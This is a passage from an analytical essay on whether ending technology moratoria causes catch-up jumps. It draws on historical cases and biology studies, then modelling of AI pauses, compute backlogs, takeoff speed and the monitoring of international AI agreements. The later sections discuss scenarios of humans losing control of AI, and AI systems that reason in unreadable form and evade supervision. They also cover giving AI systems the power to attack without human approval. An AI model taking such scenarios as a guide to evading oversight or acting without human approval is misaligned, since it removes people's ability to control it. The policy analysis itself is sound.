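*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) examines twelve moratoria, including both of these. It distinguishes moratoria that give people time to assess and manage a risk from those that take a stand in a conflict of principle or help the parties reach a bargain. The two biology pauses were mainly meant to manage risk, although Signer and some other critics saw recombinant DNA as a matter of principle. A pause of this kind ends when controls are ready, so its designers never intend to lift all restrictions. The overhang argument predicts the largest jump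 when a restriction ends suddenly and completely, and neither pause ended that way.

No dangerous surge followed either pause, and the simplest explanation is that no backlog had built up. The recombinant DNA halt was short, and the virus pause left only 11 projects stopped. Neither could have held back much work, even if nobody had written any rules.

The rules probably still slowed the return of recombinant DNA research. Scientists had been asking Berg for materials before the halt, so many were ready to start as soon as it ended. The four levels of containment let them begin with the safer experiments and delayed the others until suitable laboratories or better evidence existed. But relaxing the rules later caused no known wave of accidents, so they probably did not prevent a disaster among the ordinary experiments.

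The 1974 halt seems to have helped scientists agree on rules. At the 1973 meeting they discussed hazards while research continued, and no general system of rules followed. By 1975 they needed an agreement before they could comfortably return to work. Even Watson, who opposed regulation, had suggested the second meeting partly to limit the delay. The scientists who had stopped work were also writing the rules, so they could end the halt by agreeing among themselves.

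Scientists had less control over the later pauses. Those whose projects stopped in 2014 or 2025 could lobby and comment, but they had to wait for the government to finish its policy. The 2025 executive order stopped work before the rules were written and set a deadline for them, which passed with dozens of projects still suspended. A pause can therefore motivate researchers to accept safety rules without giving officials enough reason to finish them quickly.

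The current suspension could build a larger backlog than either completed pause because it covers more projects and exempts some related work. Under the 2026 policy, purely computational research can continue unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, so computer models and designs may improve while laboratory projects wait. The policy also creates a government group to monitor the use of AI in biology. But a single body will review the waiting projects one by one, and the government has no planned date for resuming federal funding of the most dangerous category.

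## Wider searches for catch-up growth after restrictions end

A few well-known episodes, such as secret patents, Soviet genetics and nuclear testing, can give a false idea of what usually happens when a restriction ends. Some researchers have therefore searched large collections of technologies for jumps after a pause. Economists have also studied single releases in biology that affected hundreds of similar research topics at once, so they could compare these topics with others that had been open all along.

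### A search through several hundred graphs

The broadest search is in the December 2023 AI Impacts essay by Jeffrey Heninger, who looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which show a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation has 21 case studies, most of which chart record performance.

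Heninger looked for graphs in which progress stopped and later rose steeply back to its old trend. He then checked the history to see whether something external had caused the pause and whether the inputs had improved. To avoid missing candidates, he defined inputs loosely, so that an engine, steel or a society's general industrial capacity could count. He also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

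He summarized the result as "No". Many of the series had no clear trend, and many others paused and then grew no faster than before. A few technologies did jump suddenly, but these jumps tended to follow accelerating growth rather than a pause.

### Land speed records, 1939 to 1963

The closest match was the land speed record, the fastest that any vehicle has travelled over a measured kilometre or mile. The record rose through the 1920s and 1930s but stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Somebody set a new record in 1947, but significant progress did not resume until 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again a little short of the old trend.

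The jump in the land speed record came from an input backlog. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

The timing does not fit the simplest version of the overhang argument. The war that first caused the pause ended in 1945, but the jump came eighteen years later, about five years after jet engines went on general sale. The war also doesn't explain why so little happened between 1947 and 1963. Cars with older kinds of engine may have been close to their limit, so part of the pause may have had a technical cause.

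Heninger points out that few people were trying to break the record. Even the most expensive record cars have cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier and made the growth smoother. This is a good reason to expect smoother progress in a rich field that is free to use each new input as it arrives. It is less reassuring about a ban, because a ban would also stop rich developers from making those early attempts.

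### Pauses with technical causes

The graph that looked most like an overhang showed optical fibre performance, measured as how much data a cable can carry multiplied by how far it can carry it. Performance rose, paused, then climbed quickly back to its old trend and stayed on it for more than a decade. No law or war had interfered. Each generation of cable improved quickly and then levelled off until engineers found a new design. Most new generations required one major change, but the fourth required three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement.

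Particle accelerators show a similar pattern. The highest energy that physicists could reach rose in three waves, beginning in about 1930, 1945 and 1970, as new designs replaced ones that had stopped improving.

Both technologies show that a field can return to its old trend after a pause. But engineers worked on the obstacle throughout the pause, and the rapid growth began when they overcame it. A ban would stop much of that work.

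### Alcohol and nuclear power

American Prohibition (1920–1933) is a rare example of a ban that a government later reversed completely. American industrial methods improved greatly during those years, and brewers and distillers abroad kept working, so the cost of making alcohol might have dropped sharply once the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after, so he used consumption instead. It was lower after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

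Prohibition is weak evidence about catch-up growth because it ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, and because thirteen years of restriction may have changed drinking habits. Illegal producers also stayed in business throughout, so the industry never fully stopped.

Heninger's last example is about people's expectations. American nuclear power plants became steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, to their 1960s level. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the old downward trend to the present and predict plants a million times cheaper than today's.

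Nobody would make that prediction. The trend behind it rests on only four years of data (1963 to 1966), and Heninger doubts that it would have continued for long. A power plant's price also can't fall below the cost of its concrete, steel and labour. Extending an early trend for decades can produce badly wrong predictions.

### Why jumps might be rare

Heninger suggests that bans seldom end completely. The people strong enough to win a temporary ban will still be there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it will probably have lost money and influence. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. When a ban does end, some restrictions usually remain, as they did for recombinant DNA.

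Heninger also cites a preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that American states decided by narrow margins in referendums. About 40% of these policies were still in force after a few decades, and about the same share were a century later. This supports the claim that policies are hard to remove, but most of them did end. The wartime secrecy orders and the informal moratorium on nuclear testing also ended abruptly.

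A long ban makes a jump less likely in any given year, but it may make the eventual jump larger because the inputs have longer to improve. Officials who foresee this may hesitate to end the ban, or may end it gradually.

Heninger's next reason is that money and talent leave. New technologies often depend on investors who expect large future profits, and even a temporary ban encourages them to invest elsewhere. Investors can return quickly when the ban ends, but skilled people take longer to replace because experienced workers have moved to other jobs and students have chosen other subjects. The history of Soviet genetics supports this, as does Gross's finding that many small firms stayed out of their old fields for years after wartime secrecy. The loss should be smaller in a field that can keep selling its existing products during the pause.

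A pause in a field may also slow the development of its inputs. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing had no effect on engine development. But some specialised chips have no buyers except AI developers, so they might not accumulate unused during a pause as jet engines did.

### Warships after the interwar treaties

One reader of Heninger's essay proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the major powers from building new battleship fleets, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. Meanwhile, aircraft gained stronger engines, better wings and new methods of attacking ships. The United States began the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. By the reader's count, it then built 141 more, 27 of them large. If an escort carrier is worth 30% of a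 large one, the new ships equalled about 61 large carriers, more than eight times the pre-war fleet.

Heninger found figures for the total weight of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show a jump in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply ships, and ships in service with ships in reserve, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten.

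The main problem is that the United States built the carriers for a war, and better figures would not solve it. The country would have built a large fleet to fight Japan with or without a treaty, and no navy would have wanted so many carriers in peacetime. Fleet size depends mostly on how much a government chooses to spend. The years between the end of the treaty limits and America's entry into the war would be a better test, but Heninger knew of no data for them that were accurate even to within a factor of two.

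The treaty was also only partly effective while it was in force. American designers got more performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually withdrew. As with nuclear testing, rivalry between governments ended the restriction and drove the building that followed.

### Unused reactor designs

Another reader thought nuclear power was a good example of an overhang, because engineers had developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone had built. If governments held nuclear power only to the safety standards of other power sources, the reader expected slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster growth. Costs would still not fall to what they would have been without the strict rules.

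China has already built reactors based on old designs. In 2021 it began producing power from a reactor based on one that ran in Germany from 1967 to 1988. It has also built a small experimental reactor cooled by molten salt. That reactor follows an American experiment that ran from 1965 to 1969, and produces less than a third as much heat. These projects show that a knowledge backlog can remain useful for half a century. They also show how much engineering is still needed, since builders who had the old results still had to start again with small or demonstration plants.

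The reader does forecast catch-up growth, but it is much milder than the jump that worries opponents of an AI pause. Regulators have time to respond when an industry needs years to rebuild.

### Is AI different?

The most important reply to the essay concerns its choice of comparisons. A reader of AI Impacts argued in a comment that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so better inputs do not help much after a pause. The reader said AI may instead be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Another reader added that AI researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after better hardware arrived, just by trying methods that the old hardware could not run.

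If this is right, most of the several hundred graphs are poor guides to AI, and the best guides are technologies whose performance depends mostly on one input that money can buy. Land speed is one example, and it did jump. That makes Heninger's result less reassuring than his summary suggests, although a single example with an eighteen-year delay doesn't support the critics much either. The reply also leaves out the practice that developers would miss out on during a pause.

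### Genes that one company sequenced first

Economists have found cleaner comparisons by studying research materials whose owners restricted access and later lost or gave up control. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used the race to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical units in human DNA. A public project began in 1990 and released its results freely. A private company, Celera, started in 1999 and published a draft in 2001.

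Until 2003, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Each gene became free when the public project sequenced it again in 2002 or 2003, which everyone knew in advance would happen.

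Williams compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in 2001. She measured research on the links between each gene and human traits or diseases, and checked whether laboratories offered a diagnostic test that used the gene.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes (1,682) | Other genes (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Average publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
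| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of the restriction because the public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with genes that were less promising on average. After adjusting for factors including how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

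Williams's most useful test for the overhang argument compared Celera's genes by the year the public project released them. It released 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict its release year. Publications rose in the year of release for both groups, and the groups' yearly publication rates soon converged. But for as long as Williams followed them, the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. The results fit a simple model in which an extra year of restriction permanently delays progress by one year. This corresponds to the case in the worked example of a frozen field where progress resumes at its old rate.

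Researchers had good reason to wait for the release, because they knew the data would soon be free. If many had postponed their projects, publications should have surged briefly just after the release. Williams found that publications rose to a new level and stayed there for years, with no initial surge.

### Mice that became easier to use

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2009), Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied mice genetically engineered to imitate human diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making them: adding a gene that makes the mice prone to cancer (Onco mice) and switching off a gene in one chosen tissue (the Cre-lox method). DuPont wanted annual reports on users' research, a share of revenue from any resulting product, and limits on sharing the mice. Few universities signed agreements on these terms.

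NIH agreements with DuPont removed most of these conditions for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in July 1999 for Onco mice. Researchers could then order the mice under a simple licence from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier. Access did not change for knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations, which had been freely available throughout.

Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that first described it. Murray and colleagues therefore counted the citations that 2,171 such articles had received up to 2006. Of these articles, 130 described Cre-lox or Onco mice. They compared how citations to those 130 changed after the agreements with how citations to the others changed over the same years.

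| Type of citation to Cre-lox and Onco mice | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| All citations, first three years | +22% |
| All citations, later years | +43% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had | +13% (not significant) |
| New subject keywords in citing articles | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to the mouse | −8% (not significant) |

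(The changes leave out an adjustment period of about two years, during which new projects would not yet have reached print.)

Most of the growth came from newcomers and new topics. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that a laboratory with access could keep working on a narrow topic, but an outsider would hesitate to pay a high price to try an untested idea. New topics usually become scarcer as a type of engineered mouse gets older, but for Cre-lox and Onco mice their number grew again after 1999.

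The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests, because only 28 of the articles described Cre-lox mice. In *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides, Aghion (2016) reports a stricter test that allows for a separate trend in the restricted mice before the agreements. The estimated immediate rise falls to about 15%, and citations then grow about 5% a year faster than before. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which might have been a concern if patents were the main reward for making them.

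### Why the genes fell behind and the mice gained

The two results look contradictory mainly because one describes a total and the other a yearly rate. Work on Celera's genes also sped up when they became free, by about 0.11 publications per gene per year (45% of the average for all genes), but there was a lasting deficit in the total scientists had learned about them.

Suppose a mouse would normally lead to 10 papers a year, and a restrictive licence reduces this to 7.7 for three years. When the restriction ends, output rises by 30%, back to 10 papers a year, but this does not replace the 7 or so papers lost during the restriction. The mouse study did not test whether researchers made up for the work they had missed in the 1990s, so a 30% rise is compatible with a permanent loss. Over the whole period, articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice averaged 15 and 12 citations a year, against 21 for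 knock-out mice, so citations for the released mice may have been rising towards the normal rate rather than beyond it.

Research on the mice probably gained something extra as well, since the effect kept growing for years. An engineered mouse is a tool with many uses, and each new user may start a line of research that attracts others, whereas a link between a gene and a disease is a single discovery that leaves less to find. The agreements also improved supply as well as lifting a restriction, because the Jackson Laboratory began to provide Cre-lox mice that researchers had previously struggled to get from one another. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes had more than 26,000 others to study. Williams warns that some of the missing research may have moved to those genes, in which case the total loss to science was smaller than the loss on Celera's genes.

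After release, research on the genes rose to a steady level, and research on the mice rose slowly and kept rising. Neither study found the early rush and later decline that one would expect from a queue of postponed projects. Murray and colleagues think few scientists had delayed mouse projects, because scientists did not expect the agreements and had chosen other projects instead.

### Limits on funding for stem cells

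A third biology study, *Growing Stem Cells* by Furman, Murray and Stern, looked at a limit on funding rather than on materials. Human embryonic stem cells can become any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. ITIF (2012), a technology policy institute, describes this as a ban on federal funding, but the same policy allowed the first federal money for such research, according to an early version of the study.

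Furman and colleagues used citation records to estimate how much American scientists would have published without the policy. According to ITIF, actual output was 35% to 40% below that estimate. In the final version of their paper, they found that American research after 2003 depended heavily on scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners. These scientists could more easily find private money or work with colleagues whose governments had no such limits.

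The federal limits remained until 2009, so this activity happened under the restriction and cannot be a jump after it ended. It does help explain why such jumps may be small. If well-connected researchers can get around a limit, they work through part of the backlog before the limit ends. The researchers who gain most when it ends are then the ones with fewer resources, who may need longer to start.

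### How many separate cases are there?

Only graphs of technologies with an external pause that later ended can test the overhang argument, and Heninger does not say how many of the several hundred graphs meet that condition. If five did, land speed would be a partial success in one of five cases, rather than one of several hundred. Even if half of all such pauses led to a jump, a sample of five would contain one jump or none about 19% of the time. The search is therefore good evidence that jumps after a pause are rare in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence that they are rare among technologies with an external pause that ended.

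The collections may also favour technologies that were never stopped for long, because those leave the most complete records. A field that a ban destroyed might not appear at all, which would make recovery look more common than it is.

The biology studies, by contrast, cover thousands of genes and mice, but only one company's data, two agreements with another company and one government's funding policy. Their large samples make the estimates for those episodes more precise, but don't show what would happen when other restrictions end. The restrictions were also partial, and scientists who met one could move to a similar topic. If a government stopped a whole field, its scientists would have to wait or leave. If many waited, there could be a rush of research when the ban ended, unlike in Williams's data, but if many left, the recovery could be even slower.

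The studies of genes and mice also tested the effect of gaining access to existing materials, not the effect of an input improving for years while nobody could use it. One of Heninger's readers suggested a closer test, which is to find important inputs whose prices fell quickly when their patents expired and measure how fast the products that depend on them grew afterwards. Patents expire on known dates in many industries, so this would provide far more separate cases than past bans do. It would still be an imperfect substitute, because a company that badly wanted a patented input could usually have paid for it earlier.

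## What growing compute would do to an AI pause

If chip factories kept running during an AI pause, they would create an input backlog like the one Heninger found behind the jump in the land speed record. Calculations published in 2026 assess how large the backlog could become and whether using it up quickly would be dangerous.

### How a year could shrink to a day

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, presents this disputed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments restrict improvements in AI software but let companies keep building data centres. The extra compute lets developers make systems more capable with inefficient methods that are easier to check,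 such as very large models that write out their reasoning in readable language.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay, argues that all this hardware would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. In the scenario, AI systems are close by 2030 to being able to rapidly improve AI software by themselves, a process often called a takeoff. The deal exists to prevent an uncontrolled takeoff. If the deal failed later, the takeoff would use far more compute.

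Forethought takes its growth rates from the AI Futures Project. Compute grows about fivefold a year (10^0.7) from 2030 to 2033, or about 126-fold in total (10^2.1), which Forethought rounds to 100. It then grows at the same rate for one more year and about 1.6-fold a year (10^0.2) for the next six, or about 80-fold over the seven years (10^1.9), which Forethought also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

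The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. Compute would be 100 times its 2030 level by 2033, so a takeoff then would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) than in 2030. By 2040, compute would be 10,000 times its 2030 level, and a takeoff would be about 600 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). A takeoff that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

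These results are very sensitive to the fivefold estimate, which the table compares with two lower values. The middle row corresponds to a square-root rule, under which quadrupling the compute doubles the speed.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Speed-up by 2033 | One-year takeoff would last | Speed-up by 2040 | One-year takeoff would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25 times | 15 days | 625 times | 14 hours |
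| 3.2 times | 10 times | 37 days | 100 times | 4 days |
| 2 times | 4 times | 3 months | 16 times | 23 days |

One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result, take the same time however much compute is available. If such steps make up only a tenth of the work in a one-year takeoff, they still take five weeks, so the takeoff of 2040 lasts 37 days instead of 14 hours. Another commenter thought that today's systems acquire deep new skills only through slow retraining, which would limit the speed-up in the same way. These objections make a one-day takeoff hard to believe, but five weeks would still leave governments little time to react.

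How much the backlog matters also depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if a takeoff in 2030 were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a takeoff, and the risk of extinction were 10%, the added hardware could create a new danger. More companies and countries would also own enough compute to start a takeoff themselves.

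### How fast compute is growing

Plan A assumes faster growth than the chip industry has recently achieved. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

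Growth in the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) is closer to Plan A's figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Three years at 2.6-fold would multiply compute by about 18, not 126, and under the fivefold rule a takeoff would be about 7 times faster. Three years at 4.6-fold would give a factor of 97, close to Forethought's hundredfold. If AI agents do the research in a takeoff, the capacity to run them may be the more relevant measure.

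Nobody knows whether growth would continue at these rates during a pause. AI Impacts doubted it, because AI developers buy so many of the chips. The leading developers have been expanding especially fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and that, with better chips, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. But much of the world's AI compute belongs to other users, who might go on buying. A pause that stopped new training but let companies sell their existing systems would preserve much of the demand for chips. Under Plan A, governments want the new data centres.

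### A plan to destroy the backlog

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make the new compute easy to destroy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, lists as one of its four principles that compute built under the deal should be destroyed if the deal breaks down. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the other country to keep running. If either government cheated, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the cheater's data centres. Each country would keep a reserve of compute about as large as its stock before the deal.

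Forethought doubts this threat would work. A cheater might finish its takeoff, or copy the resulting software to safety, before anyone noticed. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, or be ready to defend the data centres with troops.

Forethought mainly worries that if one government cheated, the other would choose not to respond. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both countries would lose their data centres. By 2040 China would have roughly half as much compute as the United States under the deal, but only a tenth as much in reserve, so carrying out the threat would weaken its position in the race that followed. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the lost data centres and would by then make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests giving the decision to highly reliable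 AI systems that would attack without waiting for human approval, but this would require great trust in AI.

Plan A would build up a knowledge backlog as well. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Unlike Soviet geneticists after Lysenko, AI developers would still have trained staff and vast amounts of equipment, so they could probably put those methods to use much sooner.

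### Is a faster restart more dangerous?

Forethought assumes that a faster takeoff is riskier. In a model by the economist Li Gan (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026), whether that is true depends on where the danger comes from. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. Gan assumes that without a pause, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They are judgements, and other forecasters give much lower risks.

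In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not development has paused, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. Over 18 months, compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times faster. Help from AI makes it a further ten times faster by the end, for a total of 28 times. Progress is therefore slow for a year and very fast at the end. The second half of the progress takes only about three months and accounts for three quarters of the danger.

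Danger comes from two sources. One is the monthly danger of having an AI system of a given capability in use, which Gan calls state hazard. The other is the danger of each step up to a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, which he calls step hazard. In symbols, the danger per month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly danger at the current level, k is the danger per unit of progress, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. When S rises by 0.69, all danger halves.

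Moving faster reduces the total state hazard but not the total step hazard. A lab that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so it incurs half the state hazard there. Its step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total for the climb stays the same. For example, suppose a level carries a state hazard of 1% per month, and reaching it carries a step hazard of 2%. A lab that spends four months at the level incurs about 4 + 2 = 6%. If it spends two months, it incurs about 2 + 2 = 4%. In this model, faster progress makes the climb safer unless the extra time would have allowed people to learn something.

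### Why an early pause helps even if nobody learns anything

Gan tested a 12-month pause at the start of the period, assuming that safety research produces nothing. The lab waits at its least dangerous level while compute quadruples. It then restarts at twice its original pace and stays faster than it originally was at every later level. The lab partly catches up, finishing 5.2 months late instead of 12.

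The next table applies Gan's equations to the two paths. Total danger is a sum of monthly rates, so it can exceed 1. A total of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

| | No pause | 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Months spent waiting | 0 | 12 |
| Months for the first half of the climb | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Months for the second half | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Danger while waiting | 0 | 0.03 |
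| Danger from time at each later level | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Danger from steps | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total danger | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

The pause lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points. The year of waiting adds little danger because the first system is fairly safe, and the faster climb afterward removes much more danger by shortening the time spent with dangerous systems. The pause helps because compute keeps growing during it and creates a backlog. If compute had stood still, a year in which nobody learned anything would only have added a year of exposure.

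A later pause lowers the risk from the rest of the lab's climb up Gan's capability scale by about as much as an earlier one, but it adds more risk while it lasts because the lab already has a more dangerous system. The two effects cancel for a pause that begins 12.8 months into the period, when the lab is about a third of the way up the scale. A pause that starts after that raises the overall risk. When Gan lengthened the period from 18 months to 36, an immediate pause lowered the overall risk by only 2.3 points, and a pause could start as late as month 30 without raising it.

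### If speed itself is dangerous

These results depend on the assumption that step hazard per month rises in proportion to speed, but it could rise faster than that. A developer that takes ten steps in a month may have no time to test any of them, and mistakes in one system may carry over into the next before anyone finds them. Gan notes that faster progress after a pause could then add risk, and identifies this as the worry behind the overhang argument.

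Suppose step hazard per month rises with the square of speed. Doubling the speed then makes the monthly danger four times as high for half as long, so the danger of each step doubles. In the single-level example, the fast lab now faces a total danger of 2 + 4 = 6% and no longer has an advantage over the slow one.

The same change reverses the result of the early pause. If the unpaused path keeps its 75% risk, half of it from steps, the faster climb after the pause adds about 0.29 to the total danger from steps. That exceeds the pause's net reduction of 0.17, so the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78%. The pause would leave the risk unchanged if step hazard rose with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. Nobody has measured this relationship, so if people learn nothing during the pause, it is uncertain whether pausing raises or lowers the risk.

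The model also leaves out the time that schools, courts and armies need to adjust to each new level of AI. The original overhang argument included this concern, and faster progress would make adjusting harder even if developers kept control of their systems.

### Learning during the pause

If safety research works, it makes far more difference than any of these effects. Gan set its productivity to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, which implies that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. If a lab moves its research compute into safety work during a 12-month pause at the start, then resumes development at its original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

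To resume at its original pace, the lab has to keep most of the backlog out of AI development. It originally spent half its compute on making AI more capable. After a year compute has quadrupled, so the lab needs only an eighth of it to repeat the original schedule. It can use the rest for safety research or for customers. A rule limiting the share of compute used for development could therefore prevent a jump without destroying any chips. But the rule would have to outlast the pause, and the lab would finish a year late, which a rival might exploit.

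The productivity figure is the weakest part of this result. It comes from the AI Futures Project's opinion about a different policy, which Gan had to adapt to a pause. In a version where the lab resumes with its full share of compute, a quarter of that productivity reduces the benefit of a year's pause with safety research from 55 points of risk to about 21. The model also assumes that what people learn from early systems still applies to later ones.

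### A rival's catch-up time

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

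If both countries agree to stop and the follower later restarts in secret, the gap in capability is the same as on the first day, but the follower has more compute. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 if it cheated after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to discover cheating, and the more the countries must spend on monitoring to deter it.

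In Gan's main example, monitoring begins to cost more than the countries gain from the agreement after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The table shows how the date changes with some of the assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
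| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never workable |

Gan chose the countries' gains and losses for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts for a real treaty. The example also assumes that being overtaken for a while is a serious loss in itself. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final level first after restarting, so a government that cared only about who finished first would have less reason to fear cheating.

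The general result is more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, the effect of either side breaking the agreement grows every month. Plan A's full stop would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a much larger shared interest than in Gan's example. The nuclear testing moratorium also ended when one side was ready to move quickly. But that side's laboratories had prepared designs and devices, while the countries in Gan's model need only keep their chip factories running.

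### Pausing training, chips or research

A pause that covers only large training runs, the kind of pause Karnofsky warned about, would leave the largest backlog. Companies could also keep their staff, so they could restart as soon as the law allowed.

Forethought leans towards the opposite of Plan A, at least to begin with. It would stop the building of chip factories and data centres but let software improve slowly, so there would be much less spare compute if the deal collapsed. The essay's main argument for starting this way is that governments could still build more later, whereas reversing a build-up would mean destroying valuable property.

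Limiting progress in hardware rather than software has drawbacks. Software is easier to steal or copy than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit more from progress in software than in hardware. Developers with little compute might also turn to small, efficient systems that reason in a form people can't read, which would be harder to supervise. Forethought says it does not know which approach is safer. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant also preferred heavy limits on the supply of compute, and guessed that these alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

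Another participant thought limits on chips would fail because researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. They wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research and, if possible, to ban new laboratories, investment in AI research and the training of researchers. Wartime secrecy orders slowed follow-on invention, but outsiders soon rediscovered public-key cryptography. An algorithm that runs on modest hardware might be as easy to rediscover.

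Others in the discussion objected that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. They also argued that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, so the deal would survive only if both were convinced that doing so was too dangerous. Another participant doubted that small laboratories were much of a threat, arguing that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a limit on chips would slow progress in algorithms too.

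The table shows what would build up under each kind of pause and what developers would need to return to full speed.

| What the pause covers | What builds up | What developers need to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, data centres and untested algorithms | Permission |
| Training runs and new chips | Untested algorithms | Permission, and years of construction to reach the old trend in compute |
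| Training runs, new chips and research | Little, apart from secret or foreign work | Permission, construction, and new teams |

The widest pause would probably have the slowest restart, for the same reasons that Soviet genetics recovered slowly. It would also do the most damage to useful work, and could harm safety research if governments failed to exempt it. Secret projects would also matter more, because a hidden stock of chips gives a larger advantage when everyone else has few.

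### The current positions

Altman's 2023 case for moving early to prevent a compute overhang has weakened as compute has become less scarce. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the capacity added each quarter grows about sixfold in two years, and moving early can't prevent an overhang if the early movers also greatly expand the supply of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an advanced system might find designs that need far less compute, which is also an objection to any pause that limits only hardware.

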